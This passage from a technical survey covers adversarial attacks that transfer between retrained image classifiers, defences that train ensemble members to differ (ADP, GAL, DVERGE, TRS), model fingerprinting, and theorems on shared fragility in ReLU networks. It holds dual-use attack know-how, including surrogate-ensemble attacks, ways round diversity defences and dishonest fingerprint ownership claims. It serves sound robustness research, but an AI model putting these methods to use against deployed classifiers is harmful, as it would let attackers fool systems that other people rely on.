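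The theorem limits how far the attacker falls short of the best shared attack. It does not guarantee that the best shared attack often succeeds, and that attack would fail too if retrained networks had no weakness in common. Yao and colleagues attacked a separately trained ResNet-18 using up to 18 other networks and found that the attack succeeded more often as they used more networks. Those 18 differed in architecture and regularisation, so the experiments do not isolate the benefit of extra seeds.

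*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence. The attacks used iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The attacker had either one network or four independently trained networks of each of four architectures, and the target had a different architecture.

| Target architecture | One network per architecture | Four networks per architecture |
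|---|---|---|
| PreResNet110 | 87.0% | 96.5% |
| PreResNet164 | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| VGG16 | 45.0% | 59.8% |
| VGG19 | 45.6% | 59.1% |

Extra retrained copies helped even against an architecture the attacker had not trained. Against PreResNet110, they removed about three quarters of the failures.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Gubri and colleagues looked for a substitute that takes less. They trained a single network while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and adding random noise, and saved copies of its weights along the way. These copies approximate draws from the Bayesian posterior, the range of weights that are plausible given the data. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of these copies was as effective as four to six independently trained networks and took 2.5 to 3.5 times less computation to train. On CIFAR-10 it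 matched about three or four networks under iterated attacks with an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation. Under most ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST it beat all 15 independently trained networks that they tried, but there the independently trained networks often gave zero gradients, so the attacks failed for a reason unrelated to shared weaknesses. Gubri and colleagues still consider independently trained networks ideal for an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training method and has unlimited computing power.

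Adding networks need not slow the attack. Gubri and colleagues used only one network per architecture at each step and cycled through the rest. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a similar saving. An attack computed on four networks had an average success rate of 45.2% over eight targets, compared with 40.6% for one limited to three. Changing which three of the four were used at each step restored the rate to 45.2%. Using two at a time gave 44.4% and cut the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes.

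The gains continue with larger sets of classifiers but slow down. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 publicly available classifiers of many architectures to make targeted attacks. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, though this pattern must end before the rate reaches 100%. They also found that averaging the gradients stops working with many classifiers, because the gradients point in such different directions that they almost cancel. They solved this with methods that favour directions on which the gradients agree.

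How well an attack transfers depends on the kinds of network used to build it, not just the number. In a benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), an attack built on four convolutional networks together fooled each of them on more than 99% of images, but fooled four unseen vision transformers on only 32% to 68%. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that building attacks without any ordinarily trained networks hardly affected their success against adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. It advises an attacker with few networks to mix training methods before mixing architectures. If the attacker knows the target is a retrained copy, however, the natural choice is more networks of the same design trained from different seeds, and buyers who pooled their copies would not have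 to train any.

### Fooling one network and sparing its twin

An attacker can search for weaknesses that only one copy has, as well as those that all copies share. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) trained five convolutional networks on MNIST, varying only their starting weights. Using four of the networks and 25 images of the digit 0, they chose in advance which networks should classify the images as 9 and which should still classify them as 0. They then adjusted each image to bring every network's output as close as possible to the label chosen for that network.

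Khan and colleagues studied four networks using 25 images. For every image and each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the networks, they found a perturbation that fooled every network in the subset and no others. They could also make each fooled network give a different, randomly chosen wrong answer. They conclude that such networks do not "think alike" at all.

Even quite similar networks can be fooled selectively, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose again that two networks are linear near the image, that the angle between their gradients is θ, and that the first network's boundary is at distance d. To leave the second network's margin unchanged, the perturbation must be at right angles to that network's gradient. The shortest such perturbation that reaches the first network's boundary has length d/sin θ. If cos θ is 0.3, this is only 5% more than d. Even if cos θ is 0.9, it is 2.3 times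 d, which many attack budgets would allow. Selective fooling therefore shows little more than that the networks' gradients are not almost identical.

One of the 15 subsets consisted of all four networks, so the experiment also found perturbations that fooled all of them at once. On average, perturbations were smaller when they fooled more networks and spared fewer. Shared weaknesses could explain this, since a change that fools one network would then tend to fool the rest, and sparing them would require a larger change. Khan and colleagues instead suspect that their search did not find the smallest possible perturbations. They also showed the images to the fifth network, which was not used in the attack, and its confidence in the correct answer was lower for images that fooled more of the other four.

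Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tested whether a perturbation could fool one network without fooling others that the attacker had never seen. He trained a target ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ten more from new starting weights. At each PGD step, he changed the image to push the target toward a chosen wrong class and the other ten toward the correct class. He then tested the final image on a newly trained ResNet18.

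| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Same wrong class from a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2. Transfer almost disappeared, although the attack worked nearly as well as before on the first network. This is a much cleaner separation than He and colleagues achieved, probably because Nakkiran avoided shared weaknesses at every step rather than only subtracting a direction at the end. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Nakkiran counted a transfer only when the new network predicted the chosen wrong class.

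The experiment proves that a network has weaknesses of its own, and that an attacker who looks for them can find them on nearly every image. It does not rule out shared weaknesses. Ordinary PGD, which is not designed to find shared weaknesses, still transferred 52.1% and 82.5% of the time in the same tests. Nakkiran's method even depends on retrained networks being somewhat similar, because otherwise keeping ten of them correct would not keep an eleventh correct. Examples that fail to transfer do little to help a defender, since the attacker chooses which kind to make.

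Nakkiran also trained new networks on perturbed images labelled with the wrong class that the attack aimed for. A network trained on images from ordinary ℓ∞ attacks reached 23.7% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. One trained on images from his own method reached only 2.5%. Andrew Ilyas and co-workers had argued that adversarial examples exploit useful but fragile patterns in the data. They replied that they had never claimed this of all adversarial examples, and they saw the result as further support for a link between such patterns and transfer.

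A toy problem suggests that learning wrong labels could give a network weaknesses that do not come from useful patterns. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The network was also robust after one epoch, but once it had learned the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. A second network trained on the same images would learn from the same wrong labels, so it might acquire some of the same weaknesses, but Nakkiran did not test whether these attacks transfer.

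## Networks trained to differ and networks derived from one another

Networks retrained from new seeds share many weaknesses. To reduce this overlap, a defender can use diversity training, which trains the networks together and adds a term to the loss that rewards them for having different weaknesses. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that independent training is the special case in which this term is zero. If several networks train side by side on the sum of their separate losses, each network's weights affect only its own loss, so the result is equivalent to training the networks one at a time.

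Most of these methods were designed for ensembles, which average their members' outputs. An attacker has to fool the average, so a perturbation that fools one member may not be enough.

### Varied wrong answers and diverging gradients

Pang and colleagues' own method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), leaves each network's top answer alone and varies the rest. For each training image, it takes the probabilities that a network gives to the wrong classes and scales this list to length 1. If M is the matrix with one such list per column, the diversity of the ensemble is det(MᵀM), the squared volume of the shape that the lists span. It is 0 when two lists are identical and 1 when all of them are at right angles. Training minimises

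sum of the networks' losses − α · H − β · log det(MᵀM),

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the classes. Pang and colleagues prove that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution gives the correct class all the probability, as in ordinary training.

ADP is expected to reduce transfer because the probabilities it varies belong to the classes that an attack might produce. But varying them mainly affects which wrong class a network chooses. Probabilities cannot be negative, so two networks' lists of wrong-class probabilities are at right angles only if no wrong class gets a positive probability from both. For a picture of a cat, one network might divide its wrong-class probability between dog and frog, and another between deer and horse. This difference should reduce targeted transfer, but it is a weaker reason to expect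 that a perturbation that fools one network will leave the other correct.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, work on the input gradients instead. For N networks with input gradients g₁, …, g_N, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)), summed over all pairs a < b.

This is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two gradients. In the linear model of transfer described earlier, an attack cannot transfer at any budget once the cosine reaches zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi's ideal is a cosine of −1, but a set of more than two networks cannot reach it for every pair. The sum of N unit vectors cannot have a negative squared length, so the average cosine between pairs is at least −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five networks and approaches zero as N grows.

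"Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training" tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, generating the attacks on a separate, ordinarily trained ensemble of the same architecture. With a budget of 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), iterated FGSM left an independently trained ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and an ensemble trained with gradient alignment loss (GAL) with 67.7%. A version of the attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, left them with 10.2% and 50.0%. At three times the budget, the momentum attack left them with 6.3% and 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. GAL also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

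Some of the gain may not be due to the gradients, because Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the GAL ensembles on noisy copies of the images and mention doing so only for those ensembles. A simpler defence, training an ensemble on FGSM examples from a fixed, pre-trained network, did better. It kept 66.5% accuracy under the momentum attack at the smaller budget, and adding GAL raised this to 74.1%.

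### Learning from each other's distilled features

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, try to identify each network's weaknesses and teach the other networks not to share them. Their method starts from independently trained networks and repeats the following steps:

1. Take two training images at random, say a ship and a cat. Change the ship image slightly until a chosen layer of network A responds to it almost as it responds to the cat. The picture still looks like a ship to a person, but network A tends to classify it as a cat.
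2. Train the other networks to classify the altered picture as a ship.
3. Do the same with every other network in the place of A.

The first step is called feature distillation, because the altered picture contains the fragile patterns that network A associates with cats. The loss for network i is

Σ L_i(x′_j, y_s), summed over all j ≠ i,

where x′_j is the picture distilled from network j and y_s is the class of the image it was made from.

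This resembles adversarial training, but a network in ordinary adversarial training is trained on attacks against itself and so has to stop using its own fragile patterns. In DVERGE, each network only has to avoid the patterns that the others use, so it can keep different fragile patterns, which help it classify normal images. Three DVERGE networks together reached 91.3% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.9% for three independently trained networks and 77.2% for three adversarially trained ones.

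Yang and colleagues measured transfer between the members of each ensemble with 50-step PGD and a budget of 0.03. Each ensemble had three ResNet-20 networks, and the attacks used 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly. Only 3–6% of successful attacks transferred between DVERGE networks, compared with 60–70% between ADP networks. Two of the three GAL networks remained very similar, with more than 80% of attacks transferring between them.

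For comparison, Ravikumar and colleagues found a transfer rate of 89.9% between independently trained ResNet18 networks under PGD with almost the same budget. ADP may therefore reduce transfer somewhat, but differences in architecture and attack settings could also explain the gap. DVERGE's reduction is far too large for such differences to explain.

Even DVERGE can leave some pairs of networks vulnerable to the same attacks. A larger budget in the distillation step generally lowers transfer. With three networks, raising this budget from 0.03 to 0.07 cut the transfer rate from 8–10% to 3–6%. But when Yang and colleagues trained five networks with a budget of 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second network fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred in the other direction. They leave finding the cause to future work. If two customers received those copies, an attack on one would often work on the other,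 even if the average transfer rate across all pairs were low.

### Why smoothness matters

*TRS* (2021) offers an explanation for GAL's poor results. The gradient at an image describes the loss only near that image. If the gradient changes direction quickly, two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the image and nearly parallel ones a short distance away. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can still find a direction that fools both networks. The paper's theorems relate transfer to how smooth the networks are as well as how similar their gradients are.

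The training method, transferability reduced smooth (TRS), accordingly adds two terms for each pair of networks F and G:

λ_a · |cos(∇ℓ_F, ∇ℓ_G)| + λ_b · max (‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖),

where ℓ_F and ℓ_G are the losses and the maximum is over all points x̂ within a distance δ of the training image. The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it favours gradients at right angles, not opposite ones. The second finds the nearby point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. Shorter gradients tend to make a network's loss smoother.

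In an ablation on MNIST, accuracy was 0.0% with the cosine term alone under a PGD attack with full access to the ensemble and a budget of 0.1. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the training image itself raised accuracy to 73.4%, and the full method reached 93.0%. Under the same attack, DVERGE reached 69.2%, ADP 4.5% and GAL 4.1%.

These figures do not isolate the effect on transfer, because shorter gradients also put each boundary further from the image, which can make every network harder to attack even if the networks are all alike. The pairwise tests measure transfer more directly. *TRS* reports that PGD examples rarely transferred between DVERGE networks or between TRS networks, but did transfer between GAL networks, although GAL has a similar cosine term. This fits the explanation that GAL fails for lack of smoothness.

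TRS had the clearest advantage at large budgets. Under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles, it kept more than 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.06, while every competing method fell below 6%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it kept over 85%, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE, the next best method.

### Attackers who know the defence

How much diversity training helps depends heavily on which ensembles the attacker has. Yang and colleagues compared attackers who have only independently trained ensembles, attackers who have trained other ensembles with the defender's method, and attackers who have the defended ensemble itself. The table gives the accuracy of three-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 in each case, with a perturbation budget of 0.03.

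| Training method | No attack | Transfer from independently trained ensembles | Transfer from ensembles trained by the same method | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 73.2% | – | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 81.4% | 75.3% | – | 44.1% |

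In both transfer tests, Yang and colleagues made 30 adversarial versions of each image, using several attacks and surrogate ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. The zeros for independent training therefore mean that at least one version of every image fooled the target, though the others may not have.

The accuracy of a three-network DVERGE ensemble fell by more than half when the attacker used the same training method, and that of an eight-network ensemble fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. DVERGE makes the members of one ensemble differ from each other, but a second ensemble trained the same way from other starting weights still has many of the same weaknesses. Changing the seed protects DVERGE no better than it protects ordinary networks, so a defender would have to keep the training method secret as well.

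An earlier and more serious challenge to ADP came from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which adapted attacks to individual published defences and defeated several, including ADP. Yang and colleagues found signs of why the earlier, weaker tests had gone wrong. At a budget of 0.02, an ADP ensemble of eight networks kept 4.9% accuracy under direct attack but only 0.4% under transferred attacks. An attacker with the weights can also use every transferred attack, so the direct attack should do at least as much damage. Its failure to do so suggests that ADP's gradients partly misdirect the attack instead of protecting the ensemble.

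Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, argue that one of Tramèr and co-workers' attacks was unfair. It started from PGD examples with a budget of 0.15, but the version of ADP with adversarial training was trained only on budgets of up to 0.05. The PGD step alone reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the rest of the attack contributed almost nothing.

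ADP showed no clear benefit in their own gentler test either. When the same attack began from PGD examples with a budget of 8/255, ensembles of two and three adversarially trained networks kept 37.3% and 38.3% accuracy with ADP, and 38.3% and 39.3% without it. Under plain PGD, the ADP ensembles were more accurate, but by less than two percentage points.

### Low transfer does not make an ensemble robust

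DVERGE networks shared only 3–6% of their adversarial examples, yet a direct attack on the ensemble with the same perturbation budget reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. An attacker with access to all the members can search for a perturbation that fools them all at once, without relying on an example made for one member to transfer to the others.

Suppose that k networks are linear near an image, that their gradients are all at right angles to one another, and that each network's boundary is at distance d from the image. An attack that follows one network's gradient will not transfer to the others, whatever its length. But a perturbation that moves d along every gradient reaches all k boundaries, and its length is only √k · d, or about 1.7d for three networks. The PGD perturbations that Ravikumar and colleagues measured on ResNet18 were about eight times as long as near-minimal ones, so needing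 1.7 times the length would not have stopped them.

The factor matters more when the budget is small. Yang and colleagues found that direct attacks with a budget of 0.01 left DVERGE ensembles of three, five and eight networks with 37.4%, 47.7% and 56.5% accuracy. Independently trained ensembles of the same sizes kept 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.8%. The DVERGE ensembles' accuracy rises steadily with the number of networks, as the calculation would predict, although DVERGE may also make each member somewhat harder to attack. Adversarially trained ensembles still did better, at 69–71%.

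Another DVERGE experiment shows more clearly that lower transfer between members does not always make an ensemble more robust. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles trained on features distilled in early layers with ensembles trained on features from late layers. Attacks transferred less between members of the late-layer ensembles, but members of the early-layer ensembles were harder to attack directly. The early-layer ensembles were more robust, keeping about 50% accuracy under transferred attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03, compared with 33–37% for the late-layer ensembles.

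Bui and colleagues designed a method to address this problem. It trains each network to classify its own adversarial examples correctly. If a network already tends to classify another network's adversarial example correctly, the method reinforces that answer. Otherwise, it trains the network to be as uncertain as possible, so that its wrong vote does not outweigh the other network's right one. The table compares two-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 under a direct PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Both include adversarial training.

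| Result under attack | ADP | Method of Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks correct | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Only one network correct | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Both networks wrong | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Ensemble correct | 42.9% | 45.5% |

The attack fooled both networks in an ensemble on the same share of images under ADP and under the method of Bui and colleagues. The latter did better because its two networks were both correct much more often. When only one network was correct, its ensemble was right about half the time, compared with 69% for ADP, so the trained uncertainty does not seem to be the source of the gain.

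Bui and colleagues conclude that reducing transfer is not enough, pointing out that attacks transferred more between their own networks than between ADP's, even though their ensemble was more robust. Their measure of transfer exaggerates this difference. It subtracts the attacked network's accuracy from the other network's accuracy under the same attack, and a smaller gap counts as more transfer. Networks that better resist direct attacks therefore appear to have more transfer. The published figures imply that average accuracy under the other network's attack was nearly equal, at about 58% for their method and 62% for ADP. The networks differed much more under direct attack, where those of Bui and colleagues kept 41–42% accuracy and ADP's kept 31–33%. This supports the more specific claim that an ensemble needs members that are robust themselves if the attacker has its weights.

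The same researchers also used disagreement between networks to detect altered images. They trained the networks more strongly to be uncertain about each other's adversarial examples, then used the ensemble's uncertainty to identify which images had been altered. The detector scored 93.4 out of 100 on a measure for which guessing scores 50, even when no pixel had changed by more than 1/255. Accuracy on unmodified images also rose, from 76.0% to 86.0% for the smaller of two architectures. These tests used standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detector could instead try to create images that the ensemble misclassifies with confidence.

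### Separate copies and the number of pairs

Transfer matters much more when each customer has a single network and the attacker holds only one of these networks. In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) designed "adversarially disjoint" models for this setting and considered three attackers. The first does not know that other copies exist, the second knows and tries to make transferable examples, and the third has obtained several copies and attacks them together. None of them has the training data, so they are weaker than an attacker who can train new networks with the defender's method.

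Abdelnabi and Fritz penalised the cosine between gradients, as GAL does, but found this less helpful with more than two networks. They therefore penalised transfer itself. For every ordered pair of networks, training takes a step along the gradient of network j and penalises any rise in the loss of network i:

Σ max(L_i(x + ε∇L_j) − L_i(x), 0), summed over all i ≠ j.

A second version of this term imitates FGSM's sign step with a smooth function, because the sign function gives no useful gradient for training. On CIFAR-10, Abdelnabi and Fritz report far less transfer than with ADP and no loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

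They also report higher average accuracy under attack than for a set of adversarially trained networks. The average covers attacks from every network in the set on every network, including itself. In a set of eight, only one in eight of these combinations is a direct attack, where a network is attacked with examples made from itself. Networks that failed every direct attack could still average up to 87.5% if no attack transferred between networks. The average may be a sensible measure for the company that sells the copies, but a customer whose own copy the attacker has can learn little from it.

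Such methods are hard to extend to larger sets because the number of pairs grows quickly. Three networks give 6 ordered pairs, and eight give 56. Abdelnabi and Fritz used every pair at each step for sets of three or four networks, but for larger sets they drew three networks at random at each step. Each pair was therefore included in 30% of steps for a set of five and 11% for a set of eight. They trained the set of three for 75 epochs and the set of eight for 130, but each pair in the set of eight was trained together for the equivalent of only about 14 epochs. GAL, DVERGE and TRS also compare every network with every other.

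Training networks to differ takes longer than training them independently, even when there are only three. On the same graphics card, Yang and colleagues needed 1 hour to train three independent ResNet-20 networks, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. A company that gave each of 1,000 customers their own copy would have 499,500 pairs of copies to keep different, and each new copy would have to differ from all the existing ones. The time needed for independent training grows only in proportion to the number of copies, and adding a copy does not require changing the old ones.

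Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, consider only two networks. They regularise the gradients of one so that its internal representation becomes orthogonal to that of the other, even if the two have similar architectures. They report that this made the network significantly more robust to transferred attacks under several norms. However, the training makes the network differ from only one other network, and an attacker could train a third. DVERGE's results against ensembles trained by the same method suggest that this could matter a great deal.

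### Derived copies and fingerprints

A derived copy is a network made from another by fine-tuning, distillation or extraction. In extraction, someone sends many inputs to a network, records its outputs and trains a new network to reproduce them. The owner of the original may want to prove that a competitor has done this. But the competitor may have trained a similar network independently, and such networks also share many weaknesses, so a test for copying must not mistake them for copies.

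Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, look for adversarial examples that fool the original and its derived copies but not independently trained networks. They call these examples conferrable, and score an input x as

Confer(x) = T_copies(x) · (1 − T_reference(x)),

where T is the share of networks in each group that give the intended wrong class. An input that fools 90% of the copies and 10% of the reference networks scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An input that fools 90% of both groups scores only 0.09. The owner generates a set of high-scoring inputs and later checks how often a suspect network gives the same wrong answers as the original.

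A fingerprint must still identify a stolen network after the thief modifies it, but must not match a network trained independently from new weights. Ordinary adversarial examples would make poor fingerprints. Adversarial examples from fixed-budget attacks transfer so often that they would implicate almost any honest competitor with the same architecture and data. Examples from minimal-distance attacks rarely transfer, but a little fine-tuning might be enough to stop them from fooling the stolen network.

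Lukas and colleagues report that their fingerprints distinguished derived copies of a network from independently trained networks. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen derived copy matches the fingerprint better than a randomly chosen independent network. Their method scored a perfect 1.0, while earlier fingerprints scored 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The fingerprints remained detectable after distillation and several published extraction attacks. The low rate of false matches is plausible because Nakkiran's attacks fooled one network but almost never made a retrained one give the same wrong answer.

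That result assumes an honest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest one can submit adversarial examples that transfer widely, instead of inputs that fool only derived copies, and present them as a fingerprint. Independently trained networks then give the same wrong answers and appear to be stolen. The false claims succeeded against every scheme of this type that the researchers studied, and also against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image recognition service. The researchers argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples in general.

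As a safeguard, a judge could train several reference networks and reject any fingerprint that also matches them. This would catch examples that transfer widely, provided the judge's networks resembled the suspect's. But an accuser with access to the suspect network could make inputs that fool both that network and the accuser's own but not retrained ones. Khan and colleagues did something similar with their four MNIST networks. The judge would therefore also need proof that the accuser had fixed the fingerprint before gaining access to the suspect network.

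## Mathematical results on what the data fix and what the starting weights fix

Theorems can prove that a weakness will appear in every training run, at least for small networks and idealised data. Experiments cannot prove this, though they can measure how many weaknesses retrained networks share. The theorems show that some weaknesses follow from the data regardless of the random seed, while others come from random starting weights that training never changes.

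Most of these theorems concern a two-layer network, which computes

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), summed over its hidden units j.

Each unit multiplies the input x by its weights wⱼ and adds a number bⱼ. ReLU keeps the result if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The sign of the network's output N(x) determines the class, +1 or −1.

### A perturbation that fools every trained network

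*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies examples that form k clusters in d dimensions. Cluster j has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a label yⱼ, and every example is a centre plus random noise. The centres must be nearly at right angles, and the theorem allows fewer of them the more they overlap. If the centres point in random directions and the noise is about as long as the centres, k can be roughly √d. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and must reach a loss low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly.

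Under these assumptions, the perturbation

z = η · Σ yⱼμⱼ, summed over all k clusters,

almost always reverses the network's answer on a new example. The attacker subtracts z from examples of class +1 and adds it to examples of class −1. If each class has a fair share of the clusters, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/k). Frei and colleagues also construct a network that classifies the same data correctly and withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/8. When there are many clusters, training therefore produces a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

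The proof starts from a result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. They showed that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of a simpler problem, minimizing the size of the weights while keeping y · N(x) at 1 or more for every training example. At such a point, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. Frei and colleagues show that all clusters contribute to these sums to a similar degree, because the margin on each cluster comes mostly from that cluster's own examples. The network is therefore sensitive to all k centres at once. Small moves against every centre add up to a large change in the output, whose size is at most 2 on a typical example.

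The same z works for every network that gradient flow can reach. The proof's formula for η depends on the number of dimensions and clusters, the noise, the overlap between centres and the balance of the classes, but not on the starting weights, the number of hidden units or the particular training examples. If z fails on at most 1% of examples for each of two networks, it reverses both networks' answers on at least 98%. Neither retraining with a new seed nor collecting a new training set from the same source protects a network against z. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred between MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data.

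The theorem proves only that a shared attack exists. An attacker looking for the smallest change that fools one network may find one that is smaller than the shared attack but works only on that network.

### Two clusters and a hundred

The number of clusters matters because the theorem guarantees nothing of interest when there are only two. Suppose that, in 100 dimensions, a cluster of class +1 has its centre at (10, 0, 0, …) and a cluster of class −1 has its centre at (0, 10, 0, …), with almost no noise. Subtracting η(μ₁ − μ₂) from the first centre gives (10 − 10η, 10η, 0, …). With η = ½ this is (5, 5, 0, …), which is halfway between the centres and 7.1 from each. No classifier could keep both centres further than that from its boundary, so a network whose boundary lies there has no avoidable weakness. The formula in the proof gives η ≈ 9, which would move the point far beyond the other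 cluster.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, half in each class, with centres exactly at right angles to each other, and the network has two hidden units. The first unit's weights are the sum of the 50 positive centres divided by d, and the second unit's weights are the sum of the 50 negative centres divided by d. The output is the first unit minus the second, which is 1 at a positive centre. Subtracting η · Σ yⱼμⱼ from that centre lowers the first unit by 50η and raises the second by the same amount, so the output reaches zero at η = 1/100. The perturbation then contains only 1% of each centre, and its length is √d/10. Half the distance to the nearest cluster of the other class is 0.71√d, about seven times as long.

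The robust network that Frei and colleagues construct has one hidden unit per cluster, each with a threshold that keeps it off for the other clusters. Only one unit is active near any example, so the 99 other directions do not affect the output there. In the noiseless case, the network's decision boundary is √d/2 from each example.

The constants in the proof are much less favourable than those in this example. With balanced classes and negligible noise, they give z a length of about 18√(d/k), which is less than half the distance between two clusters only if k exceeds about 650. The proof also assumes that d is at least about ten times k, or 6,500. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee would not apply even if such images formed neat clusters. The assumptions also imply that a single linear classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly, which makes the task much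 easier than recognising natural images. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, when a linear classifier can no longer separate the classes this well.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that ordinary gradient descent leads to much the same network as the two-unit example. They assume cluster centres exactly at right angles, small random starting weights and fixed output weights vⱼ. Each hidden unit's weights then approach an average in which the cluster centres count almost equally. The analysis covers a finite amount of training, whereas Frei and colleagues describe only where training ends up after unlimited time.

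Li and colleagues also prove that the weakness disappears if the labels identify each example's cluster. The network then learns the centres separately, and the two-class classifier built from it is as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. They report that finer labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that a company worried about shared weaknesses could change the training data, because networks trained on coarse labels learn the same average whatever the seed.

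### Fragile networks that have learned nothing

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations before it is trained on any data. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer has fewer units than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x, a perturbation of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, flips the sign of the output, and gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for two-layer networks with random weights, including very wide ones.

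A small step can change the sign of a random network's output because the output is much smaller than the input. An input with d coordinates of about 1 has a length of about √d. The random terms in the network largely cancel, so the output is about 1. The gradient has a length of about 1, so a step of that length can change the output's sign. For d = 3,072, the step is about 1/55 as long as the input. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) cites later proofs that extend the result to deeper networks with a fixed number of layers and to other activation functions.

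These perturbations follow the random network's own gradient. If the output weights have random signs, the gradients of two independently drawn networks at the same input are no more alike than two random directions. Both networks are fragile, but in different directions, so fragility alone does not make attacks transfer. The much larger overlap between trained networks must come from training.

### Random weights that training leaves alone

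Training may not remove all of this random fragility. Melamed and colleagues consider data that lie exactly in a flat subspace of the input space. The input space has d dimensions and the subspace has d − ℓ, leaving ℓ dimensions at right angles to the data. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network with m hidden units, using ordinary gradient descent or SGD.

Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the training data, because its product with every training input is zero, but it changes the unit's output when an attacker pushes an input out of the subspace.

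Melamed and colleagues prove that at any point in the subspace, the part of the network's gradient that points out of it has a length of at least

√(aℓ / 2d),

where a is the share of hidden units active at that point. If half the units are active and almost all dimensions lie outside the subspace, this is about 0.5. The more dimensions the data leave unused, the stronger the guaranteed weakness.

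A large gradient does not by itself prove that a small perturbation reverses the answer, so a second theorem constructs one. Let ŵⱼ be the part of unit j's weights outside the subspace. The harmful direction is

Σ ŵⱼ over units with negative output weights − Σ ŵⱼ over units with positive output weights.

The attacker adds a multiple of this vector to an input of class +1 and subtracts it from one of class −1. In high dimensions, the random vectors ŵⱼ are nearly orthogonal, so for an input of class +1 the perturbation raises every unit that counts against the class without raising those that count for it. If a constant share of both the units and the dimensions is available, the length needed is at most a constant times the output N(x). The same direction works for every input in the subspace.

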